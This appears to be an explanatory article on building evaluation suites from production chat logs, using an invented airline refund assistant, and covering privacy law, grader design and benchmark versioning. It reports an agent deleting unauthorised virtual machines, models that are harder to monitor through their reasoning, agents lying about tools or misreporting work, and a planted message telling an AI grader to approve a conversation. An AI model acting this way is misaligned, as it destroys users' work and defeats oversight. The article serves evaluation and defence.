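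OpenAI also forecasts how its coding agents will behave inside the company, using another model to simulate their tools. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that actions a reasonable user would strongly object to occurred in about 0.01% of runs, the same rate as for GPT-5.4. It forecast a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and says monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped their active processes and deleted working files.

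This is one of the few forecasts in the later cards that OpenAI has compared with real use, but the test had two weaknesses. Some of the prefixes came from internal use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and OpenAI checked the forecast against other internal use, not customers' traffic.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable, meaning that it is harder for a monitor to infer what the model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that they no longer recognise. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to check a sample of unflagged runs against evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning,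 such as file changes and tool records.

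## Privacy, consent and who can use the data

To replay recent traffic, a developer has to keep users' conversations and run unreleased models on them. Turning one of those conversations into a permanent test item adds to the privacy risk. The airline might delete ordinary logs after 30 days, but it will want to keep a regression test for as long as the failure could return. If it runs the refund item 60 times on each of ten candidate models, it creates 600 records, and each may repeat the customer's message. Engineers read the item when a model fails it, and outside contractors may label it. If the grader and the assistant come from different companies, they share fewer mistakes, but the message goes to one more company.

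### What a conversation can reveal

Some personal details have a fixed format, such as email addresses, card numbers and booking references, and a simple program can find most of them. Names are harder because the same word can have other meanings. If a passenger called Florence is flying to Florence, the program has to remove her name and keep the destination.

Traces from agents can also contain secrets, such as passwords, access keys and the session tokens that keep a user logged in. A coding agent that opens a configuration file may copy a database password into the trace. An engineer who finds a working key should cancel it as well as delete it from the trace, because someone may already have copied the log. Tool results can include data about people who never used the assistant. When the refund assistant looks up a family's booking, the trace may record the names and birth dates of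 all six passengers, though only one wrote to the airline.

Removing names and numbers may not be enough to hide a customer's identity. Suppose a customer asks about taking a harp on the 3 May flight to Lisbon, then asks whether her epilepsy medicine can go in hand luggage. The flight narrows the possibilities to perhaps 180 people, and probably only one of them has a harp. Anyone who knows she took a harp on that flight can learn that she has epilepsy.

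AI models can look for such details, but they miss some. For *CLIOPATRA*, researchers had several small models summarise 100 invented medical chats, using Clio's instruction to leave out identifying information. Claude Haiku 3 left the person's age in 22% of the summaries, their gender in 53% and their disease in 49%. Haiku 3 is an old model and a disease doesn't identify anyone by itself, so current redaction tools may do much better. But age, gender and disease together can narrow a group of people, as the harp can.

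### Redaction, rewriting and minimum group sizes

| Method | What the airline keeps | Remaining risk | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The real conversation with details blanked out | Context can identify the customer | Details that the model or grader needs |
| Synthetic rewriting | The same situation with invented details or new wording | The rewriter may keep a telling detail | Realism, and sometimes the failure itself |
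| Aggregation with a minimum group size | Counts and summaries for groups of, say, 50 or more | Someone may compare two reports or plant conversations | Rare failures and the exact wording |
| Differential privacy | Counts and summaries with random noise | A weak setting, or many conversations from one person | Rare topics and the exact wording |

Redaction keeps the customer's phrasing, but its placeholders can cause false alarms, as OpenAI suspected in its GPT-5.5 forecasts. Invented details usually work better if they are consistent. If the engineer moves the customer's flight from 3 May to 17 June, every other date in the conversation must move by the same number of days, or the refund deadline may change.

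With a minimum group size, the airline publishes nothing about groups with fewer than a set number of customers. This can fail to protect privacy when someone compares reports. Suppose one report covers 60 customers, 12 of whom mentioned a medical problem, and another covers 59 of the same customers, 11 of whom did. Both groups exceed a minimum of 50, but subtraction reveals that the customer missing from the second report mentioned a medical problem.

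An attacker may also plant conversations to get around the minimum. In *CLIOPATRA*, such an attack on a local copy of Clio recovered the disease from up to 65% of invented medical chats, and nearly all of its answers were correct. The 65% figure came from a test with Qwen models and about 1,000 chats. It was 17% with Claude models, and it fell to 2% in a collection of 100,000 chats, even though the attacker knew more about each target. The risk to any one user of a large service may therefore be small, but a privacy promise should protect every user.

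### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence what a system publishes. Let M be a method that involves some randomness, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

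A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a report produced without the harpist's conversation would have a 1% chance of mentioning harps. Including her conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so a reader who sees harps in the report learns little about whether she wrote to the airline.

Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts. If the airline publishes the number of refund conversations from its outage with ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A true count of 60 would come out between 55 and 65 more than 90% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But the same noise would hide a failure that affected only two customers.

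*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations. It groups the conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the small ones. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversations. This privacy guarantee holds even if the models ignore their instructions, whereas Clio's privacy depends partly on models following instructions to leave out personal details.

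Urania's privacy protections caused a large loss of topics. The table shows how closely the topics in its summaries matched those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total ε is the sum of the amounts Liu, Cohen and colleagues used for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.907 |
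| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the "high" setting gives a fairly weak guarantee, since one conversation could in theory make an output e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. Actual leaks are usually much smaller. The loss of topics came largely from the clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest setting and 300 at the strongest.

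AI evaluators preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds of summary averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the evaluator rated them separately.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user. If a customer has ten conversations, the limit on what those conversations reveal together can be ten times as high, so an ε of 5 can rise to 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. *SHIP* (2026) points out that most earlier private methods count each attribute separately. With such a method, the airline would learn roughly how many conversations were in Portuguese and how many involved failed refunds, but not how many fit both descriptions.

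Google has used Urania on text prompts for image generation, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The paper states that the summaries won't contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. That claim is stronger than the mathematical guarantee, which only limits how much one conversation can change the result.

The airline could not publish a customer's conversation word for word under any useful setting of differential privacy, because that output would depend entirely on one record. The method is better for finding and counting common problems. An engineer who learns from a differentially private summary that refund conversations often go wrong can then write a test item with an invented customer.

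### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It still covers a conversation after the customer's name has been replaced with a code if the airline can match the conversation to a booking. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Coded conversations might therefore not be personal data for an outside grading company, even though they are for the airline, which has the bookings.

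Under purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one. The airline collected the refund conversation to help a customer. Whether it can reuse the conversation to test its assistant depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what customers would expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the airline has. Fixing the refund assistant is close to the original purpose, but selling the conversation to another developer is not.

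The airline also needs a lawful basis, most likely the customer's consent or its own legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, sets out a test for legitimate interest in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must also need the data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

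The airline can easily state its legitimate interest in the refund test, which is to stop its assistant from making false promises about money. It is harder to show that using the customer's real details is necessary. If a version with an invented name, flight and date fails just as often, the airline has little reason to keep the real one in its suite. Using the harpist's question about epilepsy medicine would require more than a legitimate interest, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection and usually requires explicit consent or another special ground.

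The Board's opinion is mainly about AI models. The Board does not accept that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone will extract personal data about the people in its training data and that such data will appear in answers to queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case.

Only answering the refund item doesn't change a candidate model's weights, so the model doesn't retain the item. The opinion matters if someone later trains on the item, and it also matters to an airline that buys a model, because authorities may ask whether the airline properly checked if the developer had trained it unlawfully. If the developer used personal data unlawfully but then made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect later use of the model. The GDPR would still apply to new conversations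 with it.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data about how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must still follow the GDPR, so Article 72 doesn't allow them to keep every conversation indefinitely.

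### What users agree to, and for how long

OpenAI's simulations use conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues report that an automatic process removed account identifiers and identifying information before the conversations were used in the evaluations. They published only overall rates and comparisons. The opt-out protects users who know about it, but leaving out the people who opt out can bias the measured rates.

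Courts now have to decide whether users have really agreed. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's argument that a ChatGPT user had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which tell users that the company may disclose their prompts to third parties. An American court may accept this, but the GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given, and accepting a long set of terms would rarely meet that standard.

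In a separate proposed class action, two users allege that reviewers at outside companies read millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The alleged review is the same kind of work as labelling test items, so the airline would be wise to tell its customers plainly that people may read their messages.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep new chats for up to five years if users of its consumer plans let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. That year, OpenAI told users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or had to keep them for legal or security reasons. A test item built from a de-identified chat could therefore remain in use after the user deletes the original.

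### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can also stop a developer from deleting conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles to train ChatGPT, and they wanted logs that might show the model reproducing their work. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. This included chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase.

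Law360 reports that in June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld OpenAI's duty to keep logs, despite the company's privacy objections. A later order ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The publishers then obtained some of the logs. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Wang refused to reconsider in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that the data was de-identified and covered by a protective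 order.

OpenAI also proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only some of the conversations. Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

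The dispute has since turned to what OpenAI kept for its own use. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of making billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and of misdescribing stores of de-identified logs that it could already search. Whatever the court decides, a searchable collection built for evaluation could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer can't promise users that no one else will ever see their conversations.

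### An erasure request for the refund test

Suppose the customer whose refund failed asks the airline to erase her data. The GDPR normally gives the airline one month to act, with up to two more for complex requests. If the airline relied on her consent to use the data for testing, she can withdraw it. If it relied on its legitimate interest, she can object, and the airline must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

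By this time, her conversation may exist in many places:

| Copy | What the airline should do |
|---|---|
| Original conversation and trace | Delete them, or keep one restricted copy for a continuing dispute over the refund |
| Labelling forms and reviewers' notes | Remove quotations and booking details |
| Draft test item with her real details | Delete it, including old versions in the code repository |
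| Finished item with invented details | Keep it if nothing in it can be traced to her |
| Variants | Check each one for details copied from her messages |
| Saved replies and grader requests | Delete those that contain her data, and tell outside companies to do the same |
| Backups | Let them expire on a fixed schedule and make sure nobody restores her data |
| Overall failure counts | Keep them |

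The finished item has an invented name and booking number, but if the message still mentions the customer's actual flight to Lisbon on 3 May, the airline could use its booking and payment records to narrow down who wrote it. The engineer should change the route and date as well, and move the simulated date so that the request is still within the refund deadline. The item then preserves the assistant's failure without including information about the customer.

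To find all these copies, the airline needs a record of which conversation each item came from. That record also makes the item traceable, so the airline should store the record separately, let very few people see it and delete it along with the original conversation. The engineer should finish comparing the shortened item with the original before the airline deletes it.

Erasure can also distort a measured failure rate. The airline's sample of 2,000 conversations contains 14 failures. Suppose 24 customers ask for erasure, including four whose conversations failed. If the airline recalculates from the remaining conversations, the failure rate falls from 0.70% to 0.51%, though the assistant hasn't improved. The airline can avoid this by keeping the original totals, which contain no personal details.

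If the airline has also trained its assistant on her conversation, deleting the training file doesn't remove what the model learned. The airline would need to show that the model is anonymous under the Board's test, or find another way to deal with her data, such as retraining the model without it.

### Hostile text and coordinated feedback

Some users may try to influence the tests. For example, a customer could write a message telling an AI grader to approve the whole conversation. If the grader follows this instruction, it will miss any failures in the conversation. Developers can reduce this risk by clearly separating the logged text from the grader's instructions and giving the grader no tools, but neither measure is a complete defence. Checks that don't read the conversation, such as a lookup in the payment database, are safer where they exist.

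The engineer should also insert a few conversations that contain both a known failure and a message of this kind, to measure how often the grader is fooled. The airline may want to keep such a message in a test of the assistant, which could meet similar text in real use, but the grader should still assess the message and not follow it as an instruction.

Users can also work together to change which tests the airline writes. If 300 accounts each click thumbs-down on ten correct refusals, they add 3,000 conversations to the 20,000 that signals would otherwise flag that month. An engineer who ranks problems by complaints might put the refusals first and write tests that reward undeserved refunds. The airline can make this harder by counting customers instead of clicks and checking complaints against real bookings.

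Random sampling doesn't use ratings, so false complaints alone can't affect it, but large numbers of fake conversations can. If someone adds 5,000 staged failures to the airline's million conversations, the measured failure rate rises from 0.69% to about 1.18%. The airline can limit each account's share of the sample and investigate sudden groups of similar messages. It shouldn't automatically delete all such groups, because a real outage also produces many similar complaints in one afternoon.

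### What outsiders can do without private logs

Academic researchers and government testers rarely have access to a developer's logs. The developer can instead run studies for them and release only summaries. *CLIOPATRA* describes an August 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that an outside testing team failed to identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* objects that this audit didn't consider a researcher who plants conversations before the study. That concern is reasonable now that more people can shape the questions and see the results.

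Outside researchers also can't use summaries to test a different model on the same conversations. They need the conversations themselves, and WildChat is one of the few large public sources. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and its users explicitly agreed to their release. Even so, *CLIOPATRA* notes that the dataset included sensitive chats, which have since been removed. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in a chat.

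OpenAI tested whether these old conversations could stand in for its private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of five OpenAI models. They measured 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.6, and about 95% were within a factor of 11. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a release will double a particular harm.

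Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private conversations. Their paper covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the blog post also covers GPT-5 and o3. Sheahan and Carroll attribute differences between the paper's figures and the blog post's to these additional models.

WildChat also reproduced some differences between models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in WildChat replays and in real use. But across pairs of models in the paper, WildChat replays correctly predicted which model would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider who used WildChat to choose the safer of two models for a particular behaviour would often choose wrongly.

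Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also tested the grader without it. The average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a reply can sound confident even when the model had doubts.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Raw errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with 95% of all forecasts being within a factor of 11, unless a few extreme errors dominate the average, and Sheahan and Carroll don't explain the calculation in their post. The poor results are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, 3% consist of a single greeting, and few resemble an agent's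 work with tools. The comparison data also came from ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how inaccurate forecasts from WildChat would be for a coding agent.

Outsiders also couldn't have measured these errors, because they would have needed OpenAI's private rates. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. Other developers could check this by running the same comparison on their own traffic and publishing the errors. A newer public dataset, collected with consent and containing longer conversations and real tool use, would help more than another million short chats.

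### Comparing models from different companies

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of behaviours. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations that target serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to avoid human oversight.

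Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way (a rank correlation of 0.973). This is surprisingly close for such different tests. Some models in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from release dates, which adds a little uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in the dangerous situations Petri creates. Alternatively, common faults such as invented facts or poor refusals may account for much of Petri's overall score, in which case both rankings would mostly measure general quality. The second explanation seems more likely, because 10,000 ordinary prompts would contain few opportunities for serious deception or resistance to oversight.

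The choice of judge could also affect the ranking, since an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the original judge with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may have the same preferences. A judge from another company would be a better check. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could score only the most serious behaviours in Petri and see whether the WildChat ranking still matches. Two tests can also agree simply because newer models do better on both, so researchers should compare models released at about the same time.

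## Keeping the suite current without losing comparability

The airline has to keep replacing its test items because customers ask about new things, models learn to pass the old items, and erasure requests can remove conversations. Each replacement makes scores harder to compare, because a change in score may come from the model, the test or both.

Suppose the airline tests its assistant each quarter on a new representative sample of 500 recent prefixes. A reply passes only if it deals with everything the customer asked, a much stricter rule than the one used to calculate the airline's 0.69% failure rate. In March, the assistant passes on 90% of the sample. In June, a new assistant passes on 84% of a new sample.

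To find out whether the new assistant is worse, an engineer runs the old one on the June sample. If the old assistant still scored 90%, the new one would be six points worse, but the table shows a different score for the old assistant.

| | March sample | June sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 90% | 81% |
| New assistant | 92% | 84% |

The old assistant scores nine points lower on the June sample than on the earlier one, perhaps because the June sample contains the first questions about vouchers. The new assistant does better on both samples. Its three-point gain on the June sample matters most, because that sample reflects what customers ask now.

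A three-point difference on 500 items could still be chance. If the new assistant passes 40 items that the old one fails, and fails 25 that the old one passes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Testing each assistant on its own sample of 500 would give a larger standard error of about 2.4 points.

The comparison is fair only if both assistants get the same simulated tools, grader and number of fresh runs, and nobody picked the June items because the old assistant had failed them.

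### Three parts with separate scores

The airline can't always rerun an old model, because the provider may have withdrawn it. It can prepare for this by dividing its suite into three parts:

- A fixed set of perhaps 300 shared items stays the same from version to version, so an old model's recorded score remains comparable. These items should be ones that date slowly, such as refunds for cancelled flights.
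- A rotating representative sample shows how well the assistant handles current traffic.
- A growing set of regression tests shows whether old failures have returned.

A single average over all three parts would be misleading. Suppose the assistant passes 84% of the 500 representative items and 99% of the regression tests. With 100 regression tests, the combined score for these two parts is 86.5%. With 300, it rises to 89.6%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

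*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, builds test tasks from its own engineers' sessions and refreshes them every few months to keep up with its users. The tasks in the third version involve about twice as many lines of code and files as those in the first. Cursor added harder problems in version 3.1, and Jain tells readers to compare scores only within a version.

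Cursor's list of changes shows why scores should be compared only within a version. Version 3.0 contained editing, refactoring and bug-fixing tasks. Version 3.1 added tasks on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and changed the grading criteria for some of the editing tasks. A model's score could therefore change even on the old tasks alone, without any change in the model. Comparing only within a version avoids false conclusions, but no one can measure progress between versions without rerunning the older models.

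### Adding, versioning and retiring items

Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* advises teams to write a test for every production incident and keep it as a regression test. The team responsible for the incident writes the test because it knows what went wrong. In its longer guide, Anthropic says it found that it worked best to have a dedicated team own the testing software while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks. The guide also recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, such as one of the good replies the engineer wrote by hand for the refund item.

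A version number should cover everything that can change a score, including the items, the simulated tools, the airline's instructions and the grader. Terminal-Bench now uses semantic versioning, a software convention in which the first number goes up when a change breaks compatibility. Its maintainers called their latest update 4.0 instead of 3.1 because they had removed tasks and changed the agent's computing resources.

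Under a similar rule, the airline might move from 4.0 to 4.1 when it adds a regression test, and to 5.0 when it replaces the representative sample or changes a simulated tool. A new grader also requires a new major version, but in that case the airline can regrade its saved replies instead of rerunning the old model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks. Two were saturated, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also fixed 19 others. They count a task as saturated when every model class in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. This rule is sensible for a benchmark that ranks models, but the airline shouldn't apply it to regression tests such as the refund item, which every model ought to pass.

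Items that no model passes also need checking. Anthropic says that a task with no passes in many attempts is usually broken. These checks matter more as a suite saturates, because faulty items are among the last that models still fail. According to Jain, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, after finding that models could reproduce solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests.

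The airline should also retire items when its policy changes, a tool disappears or an item leaks. It should set these rules before it sees a candidate's results. Otherwise, a team that wants to release the candidate will look for faults mainly in the items the candidate failed, and each one they remove will raise its score. Checking a random selection of passed items as well reduces this bias. The airline should archive each retired item with the date and reason, unless an erasure request requires deletion.

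### Comparing the suite's topics with traffic

To decide when the suite needs new items, the airline can compare its mix of topics with that of recent traffic. Jensen-Shannon divergence expresses the difference as one number. Let P be the share of each topic in the suite, Q its share in traffic and M the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

A topic with a zero share adds nothing to its own sum. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common.

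| Topic | Suite (P) | Traffic (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Baggage | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rebooking | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Vouchers | 0% | 20% | 10% |

For the suite, only refunds contribute: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.161. For traffic, refunds and vouchers contribute: 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.075. The divergence is half the sum of these two results, or about 0.12. If the airline adds voucher items until they make up 18% of the suite and refunds make up 32%, the divergence falls below 0.001.

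The number of topics affects the result. If traffic is spread evenly over 200 topics, even a random sample of 500 conversations will diverge from it by about 0.09 on average, because some topics will be missing by chance. So the airline should compare its suite's divergence with that of random samples of the same size.

A low divergence doesn't mean the suite is as difficult as the traffic. Refunds might make up 30% of both, but the suite's refund items could be simple requests while real customers ask about half-used tickets bought with points. The airline can also compare conversation length, the number of tool calls and the share that fail. The most direct check is to run the current assistant on the suite's refund items and on a fresh sample of refund conversations. If it passes 95% of the suite's items and 80% of the fresh sample, the suite is too easy.

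### Linking versions with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, can put scores from different versions of a test on one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together, from a record of which models passed which items. In the Rasch model, its simplest form, the chance of a pass is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

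Here θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The model's chance of passing the item is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Software finds the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures. A model that passes 84% of a hard set can therefore get a higher ability estimate than one that passes 90% of an easy set.

A common extension gives each item a discrimination value, which describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, a wrong answer key is a likely explanation, so this value can reveal faulty items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Land and Bikel that uses IRT to find probable labelling errors and ambiguous items.

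Only the difference between θ and β matters in the formula, so the scale has no natural zero, and two separate calculations may put zero at different points. The airline can correct for this using the items that appear in both calculations. Suppose the average difficulty of these items is 0 in the March calculation and −0.4 in June. Because the items are the same, the airline adds 0.4 to every ability and difficulty from June. If the new assistant's ability was 2.1, it becomes 2.5, which the airline can compare with the old assistant's 2.3 from March. With the extended model, the units may differ as well, so the airline also has to multiply by a constant.

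Items shared between test versions can become easier or harder over time. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, link four quarterly versions of the Duolingo English Test. After a provisional link, they remove the worst-fitting tenth of the shared items and link again, repeating this up to five times. The combined estimates closely matched those from a single calculation on all the data, with correlations of 0.998 for item difficulty and 0.991 for discrimination.

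This screening works when a few shared items have changed, but not when all of them have changed in the same way. If the whole fixed set leaks into training data and becomes easier by 0.5, the link will make every new model look better by 0.5. The airline should therefore protect its fixed set most carefully, even though it uses that set most often.

Duolingo also had hundreds of thousands of test takers per quarter, whereas the airline may have only a few models. If five models attempt an item once each, the difficulty estimate will be very rough. But it is easier to have the same model take every version of the test than the same person. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the models themselves to link sets of items. Running the old assistant on the June sample is a simple version of this.

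### Shortening a suite for a production agent

IRT can also reduce the time it takes to run a suite. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a paper from Meta, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs from 52 days. It estimated each question's difficulty from the earlier 287 runs and tested several ways of shortening the benchmark on the later 287.

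Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the agent's earlier answers. The Rasch version picks the question that the agent has closest to a 50% chance of passing, because that result gives the most information about its ability. This selection makes the share of passes a poor estimate of the full score, so the method adds the predicted chance of passing each unasked question to the number of passes. A more complex version estimates several abilities instead of one, since an agent might be good at writing database queries and bad at interpreting the results.

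For the fixed subsets, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The table shows the average difference from the full benchmark's pass rate, in percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
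| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing that measured several abilities was the most accurate method, with an average error of 1.03 points using 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run. In another method, She and Lin reused old results for questions whose outcomes had been stable. This was less accurate, with an error of 1.54 points even when the agent still answered 69% of the questions.

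The team nevertheless adopted the fixed subsets. Its software runs questions in parallel, whereas adaptive testing has to wait for answers before choosing the next question. With a fixed subset, engineers also know the workload in advance and can see exactly which questions changed from pass to fail. The choice seems reasonable, because a fixed subset of 200 questions loses only 0.37 points of accuracy.

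The fixed subsets also worked on five other families of agents without new difficulty estimates. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for randomly chosen questions. Estimating difficulty from a single day's 14 runs gave almost the same error as using all four weeks.

The study shows how to shorten a benchmark, but not how to keep scores comparable when its questions change, because all the runs used the same 519 questions. Analysts wrote those questions rather than taking them from user conversations. The study also didn't measure how often a shortened run would miss a regression. With an average error of one point, a shortened run can't reliably detect a one-point decline, and a subset that leaves out the refund item can't detect the refund failure at all. The airline could shorten its representative sample this way, but it should run every important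 regression test before a release.

She and Lin recommend estimating difficulty again after major changes and running the full benchmark from time to time. A full run can also reveal whether engineers have tuned the agent to the questions in the subset.

### How test items leak into training

Production data easily leaks into training sets because the same logs are useful for training. Wang and colleagues extract rules from users' feedback, have a model rewrite the original reply to follow them, and train on both versions. Their method discards conversations without usable feedback and keeps the complaints and corrections that an engineer would also choose for regression tests.

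Leaking a few test items into training data can raise a model's score as much as a real improvement would. If a model would otherwise pass 80% of 500 items, but 50 of them were in its training data and it passes all of those, its score rises to 82%.

Models can memorise tests in full. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which developers have not yet tuned to act as assistants. When asked to solve one problem from HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then continued with the next test problems in order. The leakage rate, which counts only items whose complete question and reference answer the model reproduced, was 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. It therefore leaves out partial or reworded memories. A private suite would not spread the way HumanEval has during its years in public, but it could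 still leak through the developer's own logs.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of leakage by the defence that each one gets past.

| Type | Invented example at the airline | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A finished test item enters the training data | Keep test items out of training |
| Derivative | The item stays private, but the conversation behind it enters the training data | Track where each item came from |
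| Temporal | A test asks whether a delayed flight is likely to be cancelled, and the model has trained on later messages about the cancellation | Use events from after the training data ends |
| Distributional | The model has seen so many similar refund errors that it gives the right reply without reading the details | Test altered versions that need the same skill |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer in a file or online during the test | Isolate the environment and read the transcripts |

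A private test set prevents only direct leakage. Derivative leakage is probably the greater danger for tests built from production traffic, because the training team may use the original conversation without seeing the test suite. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 documents that report or discuss evaluations, and none of the documents addressed all five types of leakage. The two people often disagreed on individual questions, so the audit gives only a rough picture of current practice.

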